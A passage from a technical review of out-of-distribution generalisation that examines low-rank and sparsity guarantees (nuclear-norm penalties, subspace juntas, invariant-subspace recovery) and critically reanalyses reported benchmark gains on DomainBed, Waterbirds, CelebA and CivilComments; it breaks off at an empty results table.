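Shi and colleagues acknowledge that their analysis needs strong assumptions about the data, such as independent coordinates and uniform distributions. They also say it can't fully explain models trained on real, nonlinear data such as the image benchmark DomainNet. They use the linear model to suggest why a nuclear norm penalty might help, and leave open the general conditions for success on new domains.

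Uniformity is the less important of the two assumptions the paper names, because the swap argument works for any distribution of magnitudes, as long as invariant and spurious features share it.

Independence matters more, because with independent features, checking the model on training-like data does not reveal that weight decay has failed. A real background may affect hundreds of coordinates, but they will tend to be wrong together. If all 626 spurious features agree or disagree with the label together, still with probabilities of 90% and 10% in training, heavy weight decay gives about 90% accuracy on new training-like data, down from almost 100% with independent features, and 10% at test. The factor that relates test error to error on the training distribution falls from $9^{626}$ to 9, so an error of 0.1% on the training distribution would guarantee a test error of at most 0.9%, without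 any limit on rank.

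## Guarantees for predictors that use few features or directions

A guarantee that compares how often each combination of feature values occurs in training and at test gives no useful bound if some test combinations never occur in training, which is usually the case with images. If the top-left pixel is red in every training photograph, a photograph with a yellow one is new, but nobody expects a cat detector to fail on it. In *Sparsity and Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, Aaronson, Lee and Li (2026) prove a guarantee that covers such cases because it requires the training and test distributions to agree only on the features that the learned model or the true rule uses.

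### Sparse hypotheses

Suppose each input has $n$ features and the true labelling rule $f$ depends on at most $k$ of them, which makes it *$k$-sparse*. The learner picks a $k$-sparse hypothesis $h$ from a fixed family that fits all $m$ training examples. With probability at least $1-\delta$ over the training sample, every such $h$ has a test error of at most $\varepsilon$, provided that

$$m \;\ge\; C\,\frac{d + k\log n}{\varepsilon}\,\log\frac{1}{\delta\varepsilon}.$$

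Here $C$ is a constant and $d$ is the *VC-dimension* of the family on any $k$ features, which is the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For linear classifiers on $k$ features, $d = k+1$. The term $k\log n$ arises because the learner must search for the relevant features, and there are at most $n^k$ ways to choose them.

Let $A$ be the set of features that $h$ or $f$ uses, which has at most $2k$ members. The joint distribution of the features in $A$ must be the same in training and test. Every other feature can change arbitrarily.

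The test error equals the in-distribution error because whether $h$ and $f$ disagree on an input depends only on the features in $A$, which have the same distribution in training and at test. A classical result from the 1980s bounds this error, which completes the proof. With 711 features and $k = 10$, $d + k\ln n$ is about 77, compared with a VC-dimension of 712 for linear classifiers on all the features, so sparsity cuts the required sample size roughly ninefold.

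The condition has to include the features of $h$ as well as those of $f$. If $f(x) = x_1$ and a second feature $x_2$ is 0 throughout training, the rule "$x_1$ XOR $x_2$" fits the data perfectly and is always wrong once $x_2$ becomes 1. A limit of $k = 1$ excludes this rule. Aaronson and colleagues use the same idea to answer the philosopher Nelson Goodman's puzzle about "grue", a colour that is green until some future date and blue afterwards. Every emerald seen so far is both green and grue, but the grue hypothesis depends on the date as well as on the object. Goodman himself argued that people who started with "grue" as a basic concept would find "green" the complicated one. The theorem doesn't resolve this objection, because it takes the list of features as given.

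### Two features that always agree

Suppose the bird feature $x_1$ and the background feature $x_2$ both equal the label in every training example, and the true rule is $f = x_1$. Then two one-feature hypotheses, $x_1$ and $x_2$, fit the training data perfectly.

| Hypothesis | Features in $A$ | What must stay the same at test | Error if the background reverses |
|---|---|---|---|
| $h = x_1$ | Bird | How common each type of bird is | 0% |
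| $h = x_2$ | Bird and background | Bird and background always agree | 100% |

The theorem applies to both hypotheses, but its guarantee for the background hypothesis holds only when there is no correlation shift. Sparsity doesn't favour either hypothesis, because each uses one feature. The learner also cannot determine which has the wider guarantee, since $A$ depends on the unknown true rule. Weight decay and the nuclear norm don't help either, because they split the weight equally between two identical features, which makes the score zero whenever bird and background conflict.

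The theorem of Shi and colleagues excludes this tie by assuming that every spurious feature sometimes predicts the wrong label in training, while invariant features never do. If the true rule is perfect, one conflicting example eliminates the background hypothesis. But if the background matches the bird with probability $p$, a sample of $m$ examples contains no conflict with probability $p^m$, which is 37% for $p = 0.999$ and $m = 1{,}000$.

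A second theorem covers distributions that only partly overlap on $A$. Suppose every event that depends only on $A$ and has a test probability of at least $\varepsilon$ is at least $r$ times as likely in training as at test. The required sample size then grows by a factor of about $1/r$. In Waterbirds, with $A$ consisting of bird type and background, $r$ is about 0.10, because landbirds on water are about ten times as common at test as in training. If two features agree with probability $p$ in training and $1-p$ at test, then $r = (1-p)/p$. This is 0.053 at $p = 0.95$ and 0.001 at $p = 0.999$, so the guarantee weakens steadily as the spurious correlation becomes closer to perfect.

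### Labels that no feature predicts perfectly

Aaronson and colleagues also prove an *agnostic* version, which doesn't assume that any hypothesis in the family fits the data. Let $\text{opt}$ be the lowest training error in the family, and let $J$ be the lowest possible sum of training and test error for a single hypothesis $f^*$. The set $A$ now contains the features of $h$ and $f^*$. With a sample of order $(d + k\log n + \log(1/\delta))/(r^2\varepsilon^2)$, the hypothesis with the lowest error on the training sample satisfies

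$$\text{test error} \;\le\; \frac{\text{opt} + J}{r} + \varepsilon.$$

The bound can be uninformative, as it is on Colored MNIST. Colour predicts the wrong label for 15% of the training examples and 90% of the test examples, and shape does so for 25% of both. Among one-feature hypotheses, $\text{opt} = 0.15$ (colour) and $J = 0.5$ (shape). Colour and shape disagree on 32.5% of the training examples and 70% of the test examples, so $r = 0.46$ and the bound is 1.4, which is above the maximum possible error rate of 1. The bound is loose even without a shift. If shape were the only feature, it would be 0.75, three times the true error.

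### Subspace juntas

Sparsity depends on the choice of coordinates. Rotating the inputs can turn a rule that uses one feature into a rule that uses all of them. To avoid this, Aaronson and colleagues define a *$k$-subspace junta* as a function

$$f(x) = g(Wx),$$

where $W$ is a $k \times n$ matrix and $g$ is a function of $k$ numbers. (Computer scientists call a function of a few variables a junta.) Such a function can use every coordinate, but only through $k$ weighted sums. The guarantee carries over if $A$ becomes the subspace spanned by the rows of $W$ for both $h$ and $f$, and if training and test inputs have the same distribution once projected onto it.

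The search is now over infinitely many subspaces, and this can make learning impossible. Let $g(u)$ be 1 when the integer part of $u$ is odd and 0 otherwise. This one fixed function has VC-dimension 0, but functions of the form $g(w\cdot x)$ with $\|w\| = 1$ have infinite VC-dimension, because the binary digits of a single angle can store the labels of any number of points. The paper therefore restricts $g$ to combinations of $t$ polynomial inequalities of degree at most $\ell$. This form covers classifiers built from networks with ReLU activations. The VC-dimension is then at most

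$$2\left(kn + t\binom{k+\ell}{\ell}\right)\log\big(12t(\ell+1)\big).$$

For many inputs the main term is $kn$, so searching over directions costs far more than the $k\log n$ for searching over coordinates.

Restricting predictors to a low-dimensional subspace also rules out fewer of them than restricting them to a few features. Every linear two-class classifier is a 1-subspace junta, whichever features it uses. In the example with two identical features, every combination $w x_1 + (1-w)x_2$ is a 1-subspace junta that fits the training data. Only $w = 1$ has a guarantee when the background shifts, although any $w$ above ½ would still classify every bird correctly.

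The theorem concerns directions of the input, so a network whose first weight matrix has rank $k$ is a $k$-subspace junta. A network with rank-one features in its last hidden layer may not be, because that one feature can depend on every pixel. To apply the guarantee to Shi and colleagues' penalty, we would have to treat the learned features as fixed inputs, but training changes them.

### Predicting income in another state

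Aaronson and colleagues used US census survey data from 2024 to test whether sparser models transfer better. They trained logistic regressions to predict whether a person in California earns more than $50,000 a year, and tested them on people in Texas. The data had 711 columns, 287 of which encoded the standard predictors for this task. An L1 penalty controlled how many columns each model used. The table gives balanced accuracy, which is the average of the accuracies on the two classes.

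| Columns in use | California, held-out data | Texas |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 82.5% | 81.7% |
| 42 | 86.3% | 85.4% |
| 102 | 87.5% | 86.8% |
| 449 | 87.7% | 86.2% |
| 672 | 87.7% | 82.9% |
| 702 | 87.6% | 77.3% |

Accuracy in Texas peaks at 102 columns and then falls by 9.5 points, while accuracy in California barely changes. Someone who chose the penalty on Californian data would pick 449 columns and lose only 0.6 points in Texas.

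The number of columns can't explain the whole drop. It rises by 4% between the last two rows, but Texan accuracy falls by 5.6 points. The penalty is 200 times weaker in the last row, so larger weights are the more likely cause, and weight decay might also have prevented much of the drop. Aaronson and colleagues claim only an association. They found that the denser models used columns whose distributions differed more between the two states, but they compared one column at a time, whereas the theorem concerns joint distributions. They also don't know which features the true rule uses.

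### When only the inputs shift

Low-rank solutions have a clearer advantage when the distribution of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and label stays fixed. *Benign Overfitting in Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Linear Models* (Tang, Wu and colleagues, 2025) compares ridge regression with *principal component regression*, which finds the $k$ directions along which the training inputs vary most, without using the labels, and fits a regression on those directions alone.

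In their example, the label is a linear function of the input plus noise, with the same coefficients in training and at test. The training inputs have variance 1 along $k$ directions and variance of order $1/\sqrt n$ along about $\sqrt n$ others, where $n$ is now the number of training examples. Only the $k$ directions with variance 1 affect the label. At test, the inputs vary equally in all directions. The *excess risk*, meaning the squared error beyond that of the true coefficients, is at least of order $1/\sqrt n$ for ridge regression, whatever the penalty, and of order $1/n$ for principal component regression. For 10,000 examples, these are 0.01 and 0.0001, ignoring constants.

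A rough calculation shows why. With a penalty $\tau$ of at least $\sqrt n$, the noise that ridge regression fits along the weak directions adds a test error of order $n/\tau^2$, and shrinking the useful coefficients adds one of order $\tau^2/n^2$. The product of the two is of order $1/n$ for every such $\tau$, so their sum cannot fall below the order of $1/\sqrt n$. A penalty below $\sqrt n$ leaves an error that doesn't shrink as $n$ grows. Principal component regression avoids this trade-off by setting the coefficients along the weak directions to zero. It loses its advantage if the test inputs don't vary along those directions, because ridge regression then also reaches an error of order $1/n$.

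This result assumes that the signal lies in the directions with high variance, and a spurious correlation can violate that assumption. Suppose the bird $x_1$ and the background $x_2$ are each ±1 and agree 95% of the time, and the label equals $x_1$. After scaling each direction to length 1, the variance is 1.9 along the sum $x_1 + x_2$ and 0.1 along the difference $x_1 - x_2$. Principal component regression with one component discards the difference, which is the direction that distinguishes the bird from the background. It therefore predicts $(x_1+x_2)/2$, which is zero for every bird on the wrong background. Least squares on both inputs recovers $x_1$ exactly.

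Eyre, Creager and colleagues (2023), in *Out of the Ordinary*, derive a formula for the error of least squares under the same kind of shift. The error along a given direction is proportional to the label noise and to the ratio of test variance to training variance. Their method needs unlabelled test inputs to find directions where this ratio is high, which it then removes from the last layer of a trained regression network.

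Removing a direction eliminates its noise but also loses any signal it carried. Suppose that in the bird example the background reverses at test time and the training labels have noise of variance $\sigma^2$. By the formula, removing the difference direction reduces the error only if there are fewer than $20\sigma^2$ training examples.

### Unseen combinations

Low rank can also let a model predict the label for combinations of factors that never occurred in training. Simchowitz, Gupta and Zhang (2023), in *Tackling Combinatorial Distribution Shift*, treat this as *matrix completion*, the problem of filling in the missing entries of a matrix. The rows are values of one factor, the columns are values of the other, and each entry is the expected label. Suppose the training data contain no landbirds on water:

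| | Water background | Land background |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbird | 1 | 1 |
| Landbird | ? | −1 |

The rows of a rank-one matrix are multiples of each other, so the missing entry must be −1. This is the correct label, even though no training image shows that combination.

If waterbirds on land are also missing, bird and background always agree in training. The matrix then has rank one whenever the product of the two missing entries is −1. The rule that follows the bird fills them with 1 for waterbirds on land and −1 for landbirds on water, and the rule that follows the background swaps these signs. Both matrices have rank one, so neither low rank nor sparsity distinguishes between the rules.

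Simchowitz and colleagues handle the general case by dividing the matrix into four blocks. Training covers three of them, and the test data include the fourth. They assume that the best prediction for each pair of factors is the same in training and test, and that every hidden feature that matters in the missing block also appears in the opposite one. This setup excludes the tie, because a perfect correlation leaves two blocks uncovered. The learner must also receive the two factors as separate inputs, whereas a photograph contains bird and background together.

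Earlier guarantees for this pattern of missing entries required the matrix to have exactly low rank or a sharp drop in its singular values, but in real data the singular values usually decline gradually. Simchowitz and colleagues allow the $i$-th singular value to shrink like $i^{-(1+\gamma)}$. For ordinary ERM with a fixed rank, their bound on the error due to limited rank vanishes only if $\gamma > 3$ and the learned factors turn out to be well-conditioned.

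A two-stage procedure works for any $\gamma > 0$. It first trains a model with many more dimensions than the final one and truncates it at a gap in its singular values. It then trains a smaller model on the labelled data while keeping its predictions close to those of the truncated model. This requires extra unlabelled examples from the block opposite the missing one.

### Subspaces from several environments

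If the training data come from several recorded environments, a learner can find the invariant subspace without assuming that invariant features are the better predictors. *Provable Domain Generalization via Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Si and colleagues, 2022) does this by comparing averages. In its model, the invariant features have the same distribution in every environment for a given label, while the mean and variance of the spurious features can change. The learner observes only an unknown linear mixture of the invariant and spurious features.

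Their first algorithm, ISR-Mean, computes the average input for one class in each environment. Any difference between these averages must come from the spurious features. The algorithm finds the directions along which the averages vary, discards them, and trains an ordinary classifier on what remains.

Colored MNIST is an example with two environments. With label, shape and colour coded as ±1, shape averages 0.5 among examples with label 1 in both environments. Colour averages 0.8 in the environment where it is wrong 10% of the time, and 0.6 in the one where it is wrong 20% of the time. If the learner sees only shape plus colour and shape minus colour, the averages are (1.3, −0.3) and (1.1, −0.1), which differ along the direction (1, −1). Discarding that direction leaves (1, 1), which adds the two inputs and gives twice the shape. A model limited to one feature on the pooled data uses colour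 instead.

With $d_s$ spurious dimensions, ISR-Mean needs $d_s + 1$ environments, because each new environment reveals at most one new direction. A second algorithm, ISR-Cov, compares the covariance matrices of two environments. Under the model, their difference is a multiple of $BB^\top$, where $B$ is the matrix that mixes the spurious features into the inputs. Directions along which this difference is zero are therefore free of spurious features. Two environments are enough if the variance of the spurious features differs between them. *Invariant-Feature Subspace Recovery* (Wang, Balasubramaniam and colleagues, 2023) extends the comparison of averages to $k$ classes. Each class can reveal different directions, so $\lceil d_s/k\rceil + 1$ environments suffice. For 30 spurious dimensions and ten classes, that is 4 environments instead of 31.

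Chen, Rosenfeld and colleagues (*Iterative Feature Matching*, 2021) study a harder test in which the averages of all the spurious features change sign, as in the theorem of Shi and colleagues. They prove that with $d_s$ or fewer training environments, there are cases in which any linear classifier above a certain threshold of training accuracy gets at least half of the test examples wrong. This threshold can be barely above 50% when the spurious features carry most of the signal. Invariant risk minimisation can also fail, because some combination of spurious features alone can satisfy its invariance condition in every training environment.

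In each round, their own algorithm takes a few new environments and finds the largest subspace on which the inputs, given the label, have the same covariance in all of them. This subspace always contains the invariant features. It may also contain some spurious directions by chance, but the same ones are unlikely to remain when the next round uses new environments. If the covariances of the spurious features contain enough randomness, each round removes at least about half of the remaining spurious dimensions, so the number of environments needed grows only with $\log d_s$. In a simulation with 3 invariant and 32 spurious dimensions, the algorithm had higher test accuracy than ERM and invariant risk minimisation with the same number of environments.

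On real images and text, Wang and colleagues applied their two algorithms to the features of networks already trained by ERM. The worst-group accuracies were:

| Dataset | ERM | ISR-Mean | ISR-Cov |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 62.9% | 76.1% | 82.5% |
| CelebA | 46.4% | 55.4% | 79.7% |
| MultiNLI | 66.0% | 72.6% | 74.2% |

The environments in these experiments are the values of the spurious feature, such as land and water, so the algorithms need background labels for some of the training images. With labels for a random 10% of them, ISR-Mean still reached 73.4% on Waterbirds. The ranking of the two algorithms depends on the network that produces the features. With features from CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, ISR-Mean scored 71.8% and ISR-Cov 55.8%, compared with 53.0% for an ordinary linear classifier.

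These methods drop the assumption about predictive strength and instead assume that the spurious features already change between the training environments. If the background matches the bird 95% of the time in every environment, the class averages don't differ between environments, so ISR-Mean can't identify the background as a feature to discard. The algorithms also need the number of spurious or invariant dimensions as an input, which is as hard to know in advance as the right rank bound.

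## Benchmark tests of nuclear-norm penalties

ERM-NU needs only a penalty strength, not environment labels or an estimate of how many features are invariant. Shi and colleagues tested it on DomainBed, an open-source suite for *domain generalisation*, which means training a classifier on several data sources and applying it to one not used in training.

### ERM-NU on DomainBed

The tests use five image datasets from the suite, each with several domains. Each run holds out one domain and trains on the rest, and the accuracy is averaged over all choices of the held-out domain.

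| Dataset | Domains | Classes | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | Four photo collections | 5 | 10,729 |
| PACS | Photos, art, cartoons, sketches | 7 | 9,991 |
| OfficeHome | Art, clip art, product photos, everyday photos | 65 | 15,500 |
| Terra Incognita | Four wildlife camera locations | 10 | 24,788 |
| DomainNet | Six styles, from photos to quick drawings | 345 | 586,575 |

Shi and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50, penalised the features just before its final layer, and averaged the results of three runs. They searched penalty strengths $\lambda$ from about 0.003 to 0.03. They also added the penalty to Mixup, which trains on blends of two images, and to SWAD, which averages the network's weights over many training steps.

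| Method | VLCS | PACS | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita | DomainNet | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 77.5 | 85.5 | 66.5 | 46.1 | 40.9 | 63.3 |
| ERM-NU | 78.3 | 85.6 | 68.1 | 49.6 | 43.4 | 65.0 |
| SWAD | 79.1 | 88.1 | 70.6 | 50.0 | 46.5 | 66.9 |
| SWAD with penalty | 79.8 | 88.5 | 71.3 | 52.2 | 47.1 | 67.8 |

The gains over ERM range from 0.1 points on PACS to 3.5 on Terra Incognita. On Terra Incognita the standard errors are 1.8 and 0.6, so the gain is a little under two standard errors. The DomainNet gain is more reliable, since both standard errors are 0.1 and accuracy rose in all six domains. The gain on PACS comes entirely from the art domain, where accuracy rose by 2.7 points while it fell by 0.3 to 1.2 on photos, cartoons and sketches. With Mixup, the penalty added between 0.1 points (VLCS) and 3.1 (DomainNet).

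Other methods do about as well. MIRO, which keeps the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one, averages 65.9% without SWAD. Shi and colleagues compared penalties added to SWAD on VLCS, PACS and DomainNet. Their nuclear-norm penalty averaged 71.8%, MIRO 71.7% and SWAD alone 71.2%.

### Where the ERM scores came from

Shi and colleagues took their scores for ERM, Mixup and SWAD from earlier papers and ran only the penalised versions themselves, so their table compares training runs from different groups as well as different objectives. *A Controlled Evaluation of Curvature Inspired Scalar Feature Scaling for Domain Generalization* (2026) avoids this by rerunning ERM, on the grounds that matched protocols and careful model selection can erase many claimed gains.

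ERM's score varies enough to matter. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) and *DSP-Reg* (2026) both use ERM as a baseline. Zhong, Pan and Lei (2024) trained their own ERM models for *Bridging Domains with Approximately Shared Features*.

| Source of the ERM score | OfficeHome | Terra Incognita |
|---|---|---|
| Ye and colleagues | 63.3 | 42.6 |
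| Shi and colleagues (borrowed) | 66.5 | 46.1 |
| *DSP-Reg* | 67.6 | 46.1 |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* | 66.6 | 47.2 |
| Zhong and colleagues | 70.4 | 47.9 |
| *For comparison: ERM-NU* | 68.1 | 49.6 |

The ERM scores reported in these papers span 5.3 points on Terra Incognita, about one and a half times the 3.5-point gain credited to the nuclear-norm penalty. ERM-NU beats the highest of these scores by only 1.7 points. Because training setups differ between the papers, none of these scores is the correct baseline for ERM-NU. The correct baseline would be an ERM run with the same code, search budget and seeds.

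The DomainNet result is probably the most robust. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances* reports an ERM score of 41.6% on that benchmark, and ERM-NU is still 1.8 points higher.

### Accuracy against penalty strength

Shi and colleagues also varied $\lambda$ and measured the stable rank of the features on the unseen domain. Without a penalty, it was about 50 for VLCS and over 100 for DomainNet, which has many more classes. As $\lambda$ increased, the stable rank fell steadily, as intended, while accuracy on the unseen domain rose and then fell.

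Accuracy tends to rise and then fall as almost any useful penalty gets stronger, because a little regularisation reduces overfitting and a lot prevents the model from fitting the task. This pattern alone therefore doesn't establish the proposed explanation that the nuclear-norm penalty removes spurious features first and invariant ones later. Linking the rise to spurious features would require identifying which directions disappeared, or comparing the curve with that of a penalty that shrinks the features without favouring low rank.

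The nuclear norm does both at once. For a batch $Z$ of $b$ examples, with fewer examples than features,

$$\|Z\|_F \;\le\; \|Z\|_* \;\le\; \sqrt{b}\,\|Z\|_F,$$

where the *Frobenius norm* $\|Z\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The lower limit corresponds to rank one and the upper limit to $b$ equal singular values. A network can therefore reduce the penalty by using fewer directions, by making all its features smaller, or both. With a batch of 32, concentrating equal singular values into a single direction reduces the nuclear norm by a factor of at most 5.7, while shrinking the features can reduce it without limit.

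The strength of the penalty at a given $\lambda$ also depends on the batch size. Duplicating every example in a batch leaves the average loss unchanged but multiplies the nuclear norm by $\sqrt2$. A value of $\lambda$ that works well in one training setup may therefore work poorly in another.

### New styles are not reversed correlations

Even a perfectly matched comparison on these five datasets would provide little evidence about the theorem, in which spurious features that agreed with the label in training disagree with it at test. In PACS, a model trained on photos, art and cartoons has to classify sketches. The sketches lack colour and texture, but they don't show a horse with a dog's texture. Similarly, a network trained on Terra Incognita might associate one clearing with one animal, but at a new camera location the clearing is absent, not paired with a different animal.

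*Spawrious* (2023), a benchmark built to control spurious correlations, makes the same distinction. It describes DomainBed as a domain generalisation suite in which only one of the seven datasets, Colored MNIST, contains an explicit spurious correlation. Shi and colleagues don't report results on that dataset. *Correct-N-Contrast* (2022) states that domain-specific features in domain generalisation benchmarks don't themselves correlate with the classes, and that class proportions within VLCS domains are less skewed than in spurious-correlation datasets.

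The difference matters especially for weight decay, which failed in the earlier example with 626 spurious features only because the correlations of those features reversed. The theorem is therefore no reason to expect a rank limit to have a large advantage on most of DomainBed, and the gains there need another explanation, such as less overfitting to the training domains.

An algorithm's success on one kind of shift is also a poor guide to its success on the other. Ye and colleagues found that most algorithms could beat ERM on at most one of the two kinds. On four datasets with mainly diversity shift, only three of the 15 alternatives they tested ranked above ERM. Qiao and Low see no clear evidence that domain generalisation algorithms beat ERM across the standard benchmarks, and conjecture that ERM's failures from spurious correlations are less pronounced in practice. For DomainBed, a simpler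 explanation is that most of its datasets hardly test for these failures.

### Elastic Representation

Tests on Waterbirds, CelebA and CivilComments come closer to the theorem's subject. Wen and colleagues used all three to evaluate Elastic Representation, or *ElRep*, which adds a second penalty to that of ERM-NU:

$$\min_{W,\Phi}\; \mathcal L(W,\Phi) + \lambda_1\|\Phi(X)\|_* + \lambda_2\|\Phi(X)\|_F^2.$$

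Here $W$ is the final layer. The idea comes from regression, where the *lasso* penalises absolute weights and the *elastic net* also penalises squared weights. When two useful inputs are highly correlated, the lasso tends to keep one and drop the other, while the elastic net tends to keep both. Wen and colleagues argue that the nuclear norm behaves like the lasso and can discard part of the invariant signal. They illustrate this with a heat map for a seabird on land. ERM uses the bird and some of the background, the nuclear norm alone concentrates on the bird's head, and the two penalties together cover the head and the wing, which becomes important if the head is hidden in another photograph.

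A single heat map is weak evidence. The analogy also has a problem, because the nuclear norm already encourages a model to keep both features when two are highly correlated, provided each feature has its own coordinate. That is why Grave and colleagues proposed it for linear models in place of the lasso penalty.

#### What the selection result proves

The formal argument of Wen and colleagues, their Proposition 5.2, is about penalties on the weights of a linear regression and doesn't involve the nuclear norm. Two inputs have unit variance and correlation $\rho$, and all other inputs are uncorrelated. Let $\hat\theta_1$ and $\hat\theta_2$ be their weights without any penalty, with $0 < \hat\theta_1 < \hat\theta_2$. The lasso keeps both inputs if

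$$\lambda_1 < (1+\rho)\,\hat\theta_1,$$

while the elastic net keeps both if

$$\lambda_1 < c = \frac{(1+\lambda_2-\rho^2)\,\hat\theta_1 + \lambda_2\rho\,\hat\theta_2}{1+\lambda_2-\rho}.$$

To derive $c$, set the derivatives of the penalised loss to zero, solve the two equations for the weaker input's weight, and ask when it is positive. Subtracting the lasso's threshold leaves

$$c - (1+\rho)\,\hat\theta_1 = \frac{\lambda_2\,\rho\,(\hat\theta_2-\hat\theta_1)}{1+\lambda_2-\rho},$$

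which is always positive. The elastic net therefore keeps both inputs whenever the lasso does, and sometimes when the lasso does not. With $\hat\theta_1 = 0.2$, $\hat\theta_2 = 1$, $\rho = 0.9$ and $\lambda_2 = 0.5$, the lasso drops the weaker input once $\lambda_1$ reaches 0.38, and the elastic net only at 0.98.

The proposition does not require the weaker input to be invariant. Suppose the weaker input is the background and the stronger is the bird, which determines the label, so that $\hat\theta_1 = 0$ and $\hat\theta_2 = 1$. The proposition assumes a positive $\hat\theta_1$, but the same equations apply when it is zero. At any positive $\lambda_1$, the lasso gives the background no weight, whereas the elastic net with $\lambda_2 = 0.5$ gives it some whenever $\lambda_1$ is below 0.75. At $\lambda_1 = 0.25$, the lasso's weights are 0.75 on the bird and 0 on the background, and the elastic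 net's are 0.38 and 0.21. The squared penalty helps keep correlated features, whether invariant or spurious. Wen and colleagues found the same trade-off in their synthetic experiment, where adding this penalty restored some features of each kind.

They also prove that, for linear regression with $n$ examples from each of $T$ domains, the excess in-distribution error falls at least as fast as $1/\sqrt{nT}$, up to logarithmic factors. They leave the analysis of out-of-distribution error to future work.

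#### Worst-group accuracy

Wen and colleagues added ElRep to ERM and to four methods that compensate for group imbalance. Upweighting gives rare groups more weight in the loss, and subsampling trains on a balanced subset. GroupDRO minimises the loss of the worst group. PDE starts training on a balanced subset and gradually adds the remaining data. The table shows worst-group accuracy without and with ElRep.

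| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 70.0 → 79.8 | 45.0 → 52.6 | 58.2 → 60.5 |
| Upweighting | 88.0 → 89.1 | 83.3 → 90.2 | not tested |
| Subsampling | 86.9 → 88.7 | 86.1 → 89.6 | 64.7 → 70.8 |
| GroupDRO | 86.7 → 88.8 | 86.3 → 91.4 | 69.4 → 70.5 |
| PDE | 90.3 → 90.4 | 91.0 → 91.4 | 71.5 → 71.7 |

Every score improved, though barely for PDE, which was already the strongest method. ERM with ElRep still trails the methods that use group labels by 7 to 11 points on Waterbirds and over 30 on CelebA. ElRep's loss doesn't use group labels, but Wen and colleagues stopped training at the point with the highest worst-group accuracy on the validation set, so the full procedure does use them.

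The improvement sometimes came with lower average accuracy. On CivilComments, adding ElRep reduced average accuracy from 89.6% to 79.0% for GroupDRO and from 86.3% to 80.7% for PDE. On Waterbirds, ERM's average fell from 97.1% to 89.5%, which seems to contradict the claim that ElRep hardly affects overall performance.

However, the two Waterbirds averages may not measure the same thing. Each group makes up at least 11.1% of the test images, so if the worst group scores 70.0%, a plain average cannot exceed 96.7%. The 97.1% average must therefore be weighted differently, presumably by each group's share of the training data, as Sagawa and colleagues did. If the 89.5% average were weighted that way too, the model would be wrong on at least 10% of the birds on matching backgrounds, which are the easy cases. A plain average seems more likely, since it would be 89.5% if the model got 99% of the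 matching cases and 80% of the conflicting ones right. Much of the apparent drop would then come from the change in weighting.

### How much of the gain is due to rank

Like Shi and colleagues, Wen and colleagues took their unpenalised scores from earlier papers. But they ran several penalties themselves, so the nuclear norm can be compared with penalties that have little to do with rank. The weight decay in this table applies only to the final layer.

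| Penalty added to ERM | Waterbirds, worst | Waterbirds, average | CelebA, worst | CivilComments, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (borrowed) | 70.0 | 97.1 | 45.0 | 58.2 |
| Weight decay | 78.9 | 89.7 | 44.8 | not tested |
| Frobenius | 78.0 | 89.0 | 43.9 | 58.9 |
| Nuclear | 78.8 | 89.6 | 44.1 | 59.3 |
| Nuclear and Frobenius | 79.8 | 89.5 | 52.6 | 60.5 |

On Waterbirds, weight decay and the nuclear norm give indistinguishable results. Weight decay alone accounts for 8.9 of the 9.8 points that ElRep gains over the borrowed baseline. This is hard to reconcile with a theorem in which weight decay fails almost completely and a rank limit succeeds, although Waterbirds doesn't satisfy the theorem's assumptions.

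All four penalised models have similar worst-group and average scores, so an unpenalised model trained with the same code might have scored close to them. The ERM baseline in *ExMap* scores 76.8%, only 3 points below ElRep.

The nuclear and Frobenius penalties agree closely, as the theory predicts for two-class tasks like these three. As shown earlier, if the network can mix features freely and the final layer is fixed, the nuclear norm penalty just limits the size of the scores. The feature matrix that produces given scores with the smallest penalty then has rank one. The nuclear and Frobenius norms of a rank-one matrix are equal, so the Frobenius penalty also just limits the size of the scores.

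In the ablation, the nuclear norm alone beats the Frobenius norm alone in ten of the 14 combinations of method and dataset, loses in two and ties in two. Its average advantage in worst-group accuracy is 0.25 percentage points, much smaller than the gains in the main results. This is a rough estimate of how much the nuclear norm's preference for low rank contributes.

#### The CelebA result

On CelebA, by contrast, each penalty alone scores slightly below the borrowed ERM result, while the combination exceeds it by 7.6 points. The uncertainty is large, though. The error margins in the ablation are smaller than those in the main results by a factor of about $\sqrt3$ for the same runs, so they appear to be standard errors over three seeds. If so, the 8.5-point gap between the combination and the nuclear norm alone (44.1 ± 4.7%) is about 1.8 standard errors.

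The effect of penalty strength suggests that the gain may have come from the model becoming more willing to answer "blond" for everyone, rather than from relying less on gender. As Wen and colleagues increased either $\lambda_1$ or $\lambda_2$, accuracy rose for blond men and blond women and fell for men and women who aren't blond. A model that associates women with blond hair is most likely to err on blond men and on women who aren't blond, so reducing its reliance on gender should improve accuracy for both of those groups.

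Wen and colleagues also cut the two non-blond groups to about 1% of their data, which made blond hair the common class. The trend reversed, and stronger penalties helped people who aren't blond. The penalties seem to counteract class imbalance, much as balanced sampling does. This can raise worst-group accuracy considerably on CelebA, where the worst group belongs to the rare class, without removing the spurious feature.

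### Approximately shared features

Zhong and colleagues question whether a model should keep only invariant features. They assume that each environment $e$ has its own linear rule on a common set of features:

$$y = \langle \phi(x), \theta^{e}\rangle + \text{noise}.$$

*Content features* have coefficients in $\theta^e$ that vary little around a fixed average, while the coefficients of *environmental features* vary more and average zero. Content features include strictly invariant ones, whose coefficients never change, and *approximately shared* ones, whose coefficients change somewhat. Discarding the approximately shared features would waste useful information, since their relation to the label roughly holds in a new environment.

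The theorems concern a procedure that learns $k$ features from several labelled environments, then adapts to a new one using a small labelled sample. They assume that content features contribute more to the label than environmental features do, which is another form of Shi and colleagues' hypothesis. The procedure also receives the environment of each training example and fits separate coefficients for each environment.

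Searching directly for the best $k$ features is intractable, so Zhong and colleagues tried two substitutes. The first applies a nuclear norm penalty to each environment's features. The other, *ProjectionNet*, divides the features among three learned projections. It predicts the label from the first two and the environment from the last two, so the middle one should capture features related to both. Extra loss terms keep the projections nearly perpendicular. ProjectionNet has no rank penalty to tune, but it requires environment labels.

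The models were trained on three domains and tested directly on the fourth, as in DomainBed, but with different training settings. DiWA, another baseline, averages the weights of several models.

| Method | OfficeHome | PACS | Terra Incognita | VLCS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
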